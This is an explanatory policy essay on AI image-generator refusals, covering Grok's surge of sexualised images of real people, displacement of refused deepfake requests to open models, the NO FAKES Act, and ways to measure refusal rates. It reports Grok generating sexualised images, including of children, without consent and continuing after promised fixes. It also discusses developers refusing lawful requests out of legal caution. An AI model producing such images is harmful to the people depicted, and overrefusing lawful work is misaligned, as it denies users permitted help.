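Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a large public example of a popular generator refusing too little. Users could ask its account on X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

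Conger and her colleagues at The New York Times used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall.

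The second estimate is higher partly because it included men and children and counted people in swimwear or underwear. An earlier AI Forensics study, reported by Computer Weekly, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it examined. None of these counts measures how many of the people depicted had agreed, although the altered photographs included many pictures of women who publicly objected.

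X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also announced a block on such images in places where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Grok's account then ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced some with other revealing outfits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

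In February, Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) described how nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts after the new limits and still got sexualised images from Grok. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered a WIRED investigation that found such images still on the platform. xAI removed the ones WIRED had identified. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

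Regulators moved more slowly than X. Ofcom (2026), which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened an investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its new limits. The European Commission had still not decided its case in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

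The restrictions sometimes failed in the later tests, but a few dozen prompts can't show how far the total fell from its January level. The rise at the start of the year is more informative. Websites already offered to undress people in photographs, yet the number of images Grok posted rose fourteenfold once an easy tool became fashionable in an app people already used. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Many of Grok's users would probably not have gone to such a forum, so many of these images would never have been made if Grok had refused.

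### Where refused requests go

Other, more determined users may turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a commercial product's filters. The refusal then only changes which model receives the request.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images. Over 41 days from late January 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. About 55.8% showed non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of other sites. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open model.

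The researchers saw only a few cases in which users had obtained such material from general-purpose services that restrict it. This is consistent with refusals working fairly well within commercial products. But those refusals did not protect the people being imitated if somebody on the board made the image with an open model.

Removing the models later didn't help much either. The community shared 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, nearly all through one archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of that archive's models at least once, but users could still download them.

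Relatively few people made the items. The most prolific user made 780, and many others could only ask someone else to make them. A request that a popular app refuses may therefore go unanswered if no skilled stranger takes it up. But nudification websites require almost no skill, and the study did not count their output.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked more directly for displacement. The US House passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. The researchers tracked weekly posts on three other sites and used activity in those sites' other pornographic sections to predict what would have happened without these events.

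On one site, the deepfake section received an average of 737 more posts a week than predicted, and 111 more people a week started or resumed posting. The 4chan request board received about 3,294 more posts a week. On the third site, the number of posts tagged as AI-generated also rose, but the number tagged "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly.

The study doesn't prove that the law or the closure caused the increases. Activity on the first site began to rise in March, before the vote and in the same month that a British enforcement deadline took effect. 4chan had been offline for eleven days shortly before the vote, and the researchers had too few comparable sections there for a strong statistical test. They also found no evidence that the three sites were removing material, so they were measuring reactions to a new law more than to its enforcement. Still, none of the three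 sites showed the lasting overall fall in activity that would suggest people had given up.

A simple calculation shows why displacement matters so much. Let c be the share of harmful requests that a developer blocks, and d the share of those blocked requests that succeed somewhere else. The share the developer really prevents is

c × (1 − d)

If the catch rate c is 96% and d is 10%, the developer prevents about 86% of the harm. If d is 90%, it prevents less than 10%. Raising the catch rate to 99% would prevent almost 3 percentage points more harm in the first case and 0.3 more in the second. Once filters are fairly good, making them stricter may block more lawful requests while preventing little extra harm.

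The value of d is probably low for people who joined the craze on X and for a shoe company, which risks a lawsuit, but high for regular users of a deepfake forum. Someone who wants a poster in an illustrator's style may feel no shame about trying another service and faces little legal risk. Refusals may therefore protect styles less than faces, even if the filters catch both equally well.

### Testing whether refusals protect people

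Developers could improve the filter tests without revealing how their systems work. They could report likeness, voice and style separately, allow repeated attempts, and ask people who know the subject whether they recognise the result. The subjects should include little-known people as well as stars. The same recognition test would show whether erasure works, if researchers also checked pictures of people who look like the erased person.

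To test data exclusion, researchers could train several small models on different numbers of pictures of the same people (0, 50, 200 and 1,000). This would cost far less than the experiment that Verma and colleagues rejected, and it would avoid comparing famous people with obscure ones. The researchers would then have to check whether larger models need the same number of pictures to imitate someone.

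Displacement is harder to measure, because a developer can't see what its former users do elsewhere. For low-risk requests, such as portraits in a living artist's style, a developer could introduce a refusal in randomly chosen regions first. Researchers could then count imitations on public websites and ask artists in each region about lost commissions. It would be wrong to leave some people unprotected from sexual images for the sake of an experiment, but researchers can study changes that happen anyway. For example, they could compare countries where X's location-based block applied with similar countries where it did not.

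The comparison should include victims' reports from other apps, schools and the police, along with Grok's own output. If reports fell in the countries with the block and stayed level in the others, the refusals probably protected people. If only Grok's output fell, users had probably moved to other tools. Researchers would need data from the platforms to do this well, and Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation's research on such images.

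## Would a clearer statute narrow refusals or widen them?

Developers refuse some lawful requests because they can't predict how a court would rule, so a clearer law might lead them to refuse fewer. But a clear law can forbid more than a vague one. The NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas, would be clearer than current law on some points and broader on others.

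In the earlier example, a developer refused a request worth 5 cents because a one-in-a-million chance of a $500,000 claim made its expected cost 50 cents. Under a clear, narrow law, a judge might dismiss the same claim early, after the developer had spent $20,000. The expected cost falls to 2 cents, and the developer allows the picture. A clear, broad law might reduce the cost of each claim to $50,000 but make claims ten times as common. The expected cost is 50 cents again, and the developer still refuses.

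### The bill's progress

The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes the bill introduced on 20 May 2026 as the fourth version in about three years. The U.S. Senate's record, *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), lists 16 sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on 18 June (Donaldson, 2026), although three members raised First Amendment concerns.

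On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of the lead sponsors, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a formal vote but that any single senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he was concerned that the bill might cover the AI images that President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion. Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

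Cruz objected again on 17 November. The bill needs to pass both houses before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It might pass as part of a larger deal. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported in June that the administration was offering to support the bill and several child-safety measures if Congress blocked state AI laws.

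### What the bill would forbid

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the sponsors' substitute text, would give everyone the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. To qualify, a replica must be computer-generated, "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as that person. The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it every five years, up to 70 years in total, if they showed they were still using the person's voice or likeness publicly. Keeping an old record or film on sale would count as use.

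A person or company would be liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public. Making one privately would not be enough.

The bill has a separate rule for toolmakers. A company would be liable for distributing a product if any of these were true:

- the company designed it primarily to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals"
- it had little commercial use apart from making them
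- the company marketed it for that purpose.

A small model trained to draw one actress would clearly qualify, but a general image generator would not. The bill would also protect the generator's developer from liability for replicas that users made with it and then published, which is the best evidence that the bill would reduce refusals. The bill's text is much narrower than Inserra (2026) suggests in the Cato Institute article *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, which warns that building a tool "capable of" making a replica would become illegal.

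The protection covers supplying the tool. A company that also ran a public feed of users' clips, as OpenAI did with Sora, could still be liable for what the feed showed.

The bill would also settle two questions that make developers cautious. Outside the special rules for platforms, a company would be liable only if it knew that a replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Using a tool to remove content would not by itself count as knowledge, so developers would have less reason to fear that an output filter could make them liable. Section 230 would not protect platforms from claims under the bill, because the bill would count as an intellectual property law. That would end the dispute over whether the section covers such claims, but on this point a clearer law would mean more liability.

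### Damages

A successful plaintiff could recover actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that was larger.

| Defendant | Fixed sum for each work containing a replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the bill's rules | $25,000 |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |

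The highest figure is five times copyright's maximum fixed award of $150,000 for each work. Inserra cites a technology trade group's calculation that about 1,300 uploads could cost a platform $1 billion. This assumes the platform made no good-faith effort and each upload was displayed or copied 150 times, the number needed to reach the maximum. A platform that made the effort would owe $32.5 million for the same uploads, and one that removed them promptly after a notice would usually owe nothing.

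The rule on legal fees would help people who can't afford to sue. A winning plaintiff would recover her legal fees, while a losing plaintiff would have to pay the defendant's fees only if she had not sued in good faith. California's publicity statute gives losing plaintiffs no such protection.

### Notices and counter-notices

Platforms that mainly host users' uploads would have to register an agent to receive complaints. The person depicted, or a representative, would identify the clip and state a good-faith belief that it was an unauthorised replica not covered by any exception. The platform would then have to remove the clip as soon as feasible, along with exact copies that users uploaded later.

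The user could reply with a counter-notice. The 2024 version of the bill did not allow this, and the user had to file a federal lawsuit within 14 days, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act* (2024). The user would have to sign the counter-notice in person before a notary, explain which exception applied and agree to be sued in federal court. Unless the complainant sued, the platform could then restore the clip after at least 14 days, but it would not have to.

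Christopher Mohr heads the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include AI developers and publishers. Mohr (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony* that copyright law is more balanced than the bill, because a platform must restore removed material within 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. He added that many streaming services, app stores and private cloud services would fall outside the bill's counter-notice system.

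The Council for Innovation Promotion had cited the penalty for false notices as a safeguard, and the 2026 text raises it from $5,000 to $25,000. The text would also treat a notice as knowingly false if the sender failed to consider in good faith whether an exception applied. These changes should deter careless complaints, but only if the targets are willing to sue.

### One national rule?

Supporters argue that the bill would replace guesswork with a single standard. According to a statement published by MusicRow (2026), the bill would "reduce litigation by creating one national rule". ArcaMax reported that Blackburn has said America needs "one set of rules for AI".

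The text would not make the law uniform. It would displace state claims over replicas only in "expressive" works, and it would preserve any state replica claim that existed on 2 January 2025. That includes claims under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, even those against toolmakers. States could also keep passing laws on sexual and election-related replicas. Mohr, who supports a federal right, called this result "the opposite of uniformity".

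A developer would therefore have to follow a federal rule as well as the existing state ones. The bill would mostly prevent states from adding new rules for films, songs and other expressive works. Mohr wants it to displace state publicity claims over all digital replicas, which would give developers more certainty but take away claims that some people have now.

### The six requests under the bill

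Under the bill, the shoe company would need the actor's written permission, describing the intended use, before publishing its advert. If it published without that permission, it would owe at least $25,000. The developer of a general image generator would not be liable under the bill, so it could let the generator draw the actor and leave the company to obtain his consent, though state law would still give the developer a reason to hesitate.

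The caricature of the sleeping senator is not highly realistic, so the bill would not cover it. A realistic satirical video would depend on an exception for uses "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". The senator could argue that the video was cruel and therefore not in the public interest, even if everyone understood the joke. The bill also does not define "bona fide", so judges would have to decide what it means case by case.

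The publisher's warm narrator is a harder case. The bill protects people who publish a purely coincidental resemblance, but only if the person resembled is not publicly recognised or has a voice or likeness with no commercial value. A famous broadcaster, the kind of person most likely to complain, would meet neither condition. The publisher would not be liable while unaware of the resemblance. Once she complained, its best evidence, that the resemblance was an accident, would not help, and it would probably have to withdraw the audiobook or argue that listeners could not readily identify the voice as hers.

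The café owner's poster would be lawful under the bill, which covers only voices and visual likenesses. Its definition does not cover an illustrator's style, despite the Electronic Frontier Foundation's warning about "general style", so the bill would give developers no reason to block artists' names.

The history teacher would be better protected under the bill than under most state laws. The bill exempts accredited non-profit schools and their employees when they have no commercial purpose. It also exempts documentaries and historical portrayals that don't create a false impression that the recording is authentic. Labelling the film as AI-made would not be a defence in itself, but it might help show that nobody was misled. If the leader died more than ten years before the act passed, the estate would have to show recent public use and register within 90 days of the act taking effect. The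 Copyright Office would publish the register, so a developer could look up who holds the rights to a dead person's likeness or voice.

Under the bill, a student who digitally undressed a classmate in a photograph and posted the result would owe her at least $5,000, and her parents could sue if she was under 18. The bill would not apply if he kept the picture to himself. It may not cover "nudification" apps either, since they are designed to work on anyone rather than on specifically identified people. A court could decide that uploading a photograph identifies the person, but the text does not settle that.

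The bill would remove most of a general developer's federal risk, but publishers and platforms would still have to interpret its exceptions. If it passed, a private image generator might refuse fewer requests, while a video platform might remove more content.

### Evidence from copyright takedowns

Critics expect platforms to accept nearly every complaint. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, says the bill creates a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much. Suppose a satirical clip earns a platform $1 in advertising. If the platform keeps it up after a notice and later loses in court, it owes at least $25,000. Keeping the clip is therefore worthwhile only if the platform puts its chance of losing below 1 in 25,000.

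The bill softens this for a platform that reasonably but mistakenly believed a clip was not a digital replica, which would owe only actual damages. A platform would get no such protection for reasonably but mistakenly believing that a replica was satire.

Copyright law has had a similar notice system since 1998. Inserra reports that studies have found 5% to 70% of notices to be false or improper, and that many companies remove material without assessing the complaint. In Senate testimony, Rives said that some people use copyright notices to hurt competitors or attack speech, and that large services find it nearly impossible to check each notice.

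These findings make wrongful removals likely but don't show how common they would be under the new bill. The wide range probably reflects different definitions of an improper notice, since one that names the wrong film is plainly improper, while one that overlooks a possible fair-use defence is only doubtful. An improper notice is also harmless if the platform rejects it. Inserra cites Google's figures on Europe's "right to be forgotten", which suggest that about half of requests to remove search results are improper. But they also suggest that a large company can review requests and turn many down, at least when the law sets no fixed sum for each mistake.

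Notices about replicas might be more accurate than copyright notices in one respect, because people usually know whether they appeared in a video. They are less reliable judges of whether a video that mocks them is satire. Wrongful removals would therefore probably fall mostly on political and critical videos, which the exceptions are meant to protect.

Takedowns could also affect what models refuse. The bill lets people send notices about tools as well as clips, so an actor could ask an app store to remove an image app that he considered an illegal tool for making replicas. If the store had registered under the bill, removing the app would be its safest response. A small developer might block celebrities' names to avoid losing its place in the store, even though a court would have ruled its app lawful.

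### What developers did after earlier laws

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which creates broad liability, took effect in July 2024. OpenAI began allowing pictures of public figures in March 2025, though developers might have tightened their rules in that first year if broad liability quickly led to wider refusals. ElevenLabs and Midjourney introduced their best-known blocks during an election year, before the act took effect.

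This is weak evidence that the act did not widen refusals, because companies with general models may have thought its toolmaker rule did not cover them. The Presley estate's lawsuit against Suno could change their minds if the court applies the act to a general song generator.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law on intimate images, is narrower and clearer. Its criminal ban took effect in May 2025, and platforms had another year to prepare for its 48-hour removal rule. Mohr calls it "the model worth emulating", partly because it did not change the liability of software developers.

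The act did not prevent the surge of Grok images in January 2026. Many of them showed people in bikinis, which the act's definition of an intimate image probably does not cover. In June, a month after the removal duty began, xAI was still taking down images that reporters had pointed out. A law about removal will often produce that kind of response, because it gives a company more reason to act after someone complains than to train its model to refuse.

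The NO FAKES Act would probably cover many of the bikini pictures, because it applies to realistic alterations of a real person's appearance, sexual or not. Grok's account also posted them publicly, but the Act leaves unclear whether X would count as hosting a user's material or as publishing its own. If X counted as a publisher, it would have a strong reason to make Grok refuse.

Denmark's government took a broader approach in 2025, proposing a right for people to object to realistic AI imitations of their appearance and voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. Neither that proposal nor the start of the American removal duty led OpenAI to change its general rule on likeness, which has had the same wording since October 2025. OpenAI may still have changed its filters, since it can do so without revising its policies.

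### Measuring the effect

The NO FAKES Act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, which would give researchers six months to measure refusals beforehand. They could send the same prompts to the main generators before and after the Act took effect, with separate sets for endorsements, satire, history, accidental resemblance and artists' styles. They would need about 700 prompts per set in each period to detect a rise in refusals from 10% to 15%.

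Researchers testing the effect of a clearer United States statute should send the same prompts from countries without such a law, because a new model can change refusal rates for unrelated reasons. If refusals rose only in the United States, and mainly for satire and history, critics would be right that the statute leads developers to refuse more. If refusals of lawful advertising and satire fell while sexual requests remained blocked, supporters would be right that it narrows refusals. A national law in a small country such as Denmark would allow a similar comparison with its neighbours, as long as developers applied different filters there.

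Platforms need a separate test. They could publish a random sample of likeness complaints, with private details removed, and let independent lawyers judge which were valid. Researchers would also need to know how many invalid complaints led to removals and how many of those clips the platform later restored. Platforms already receive complaints under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so they could start publishing samples of those without waiting for Congress, provided that reviewers examined the intimate images under strict controls.
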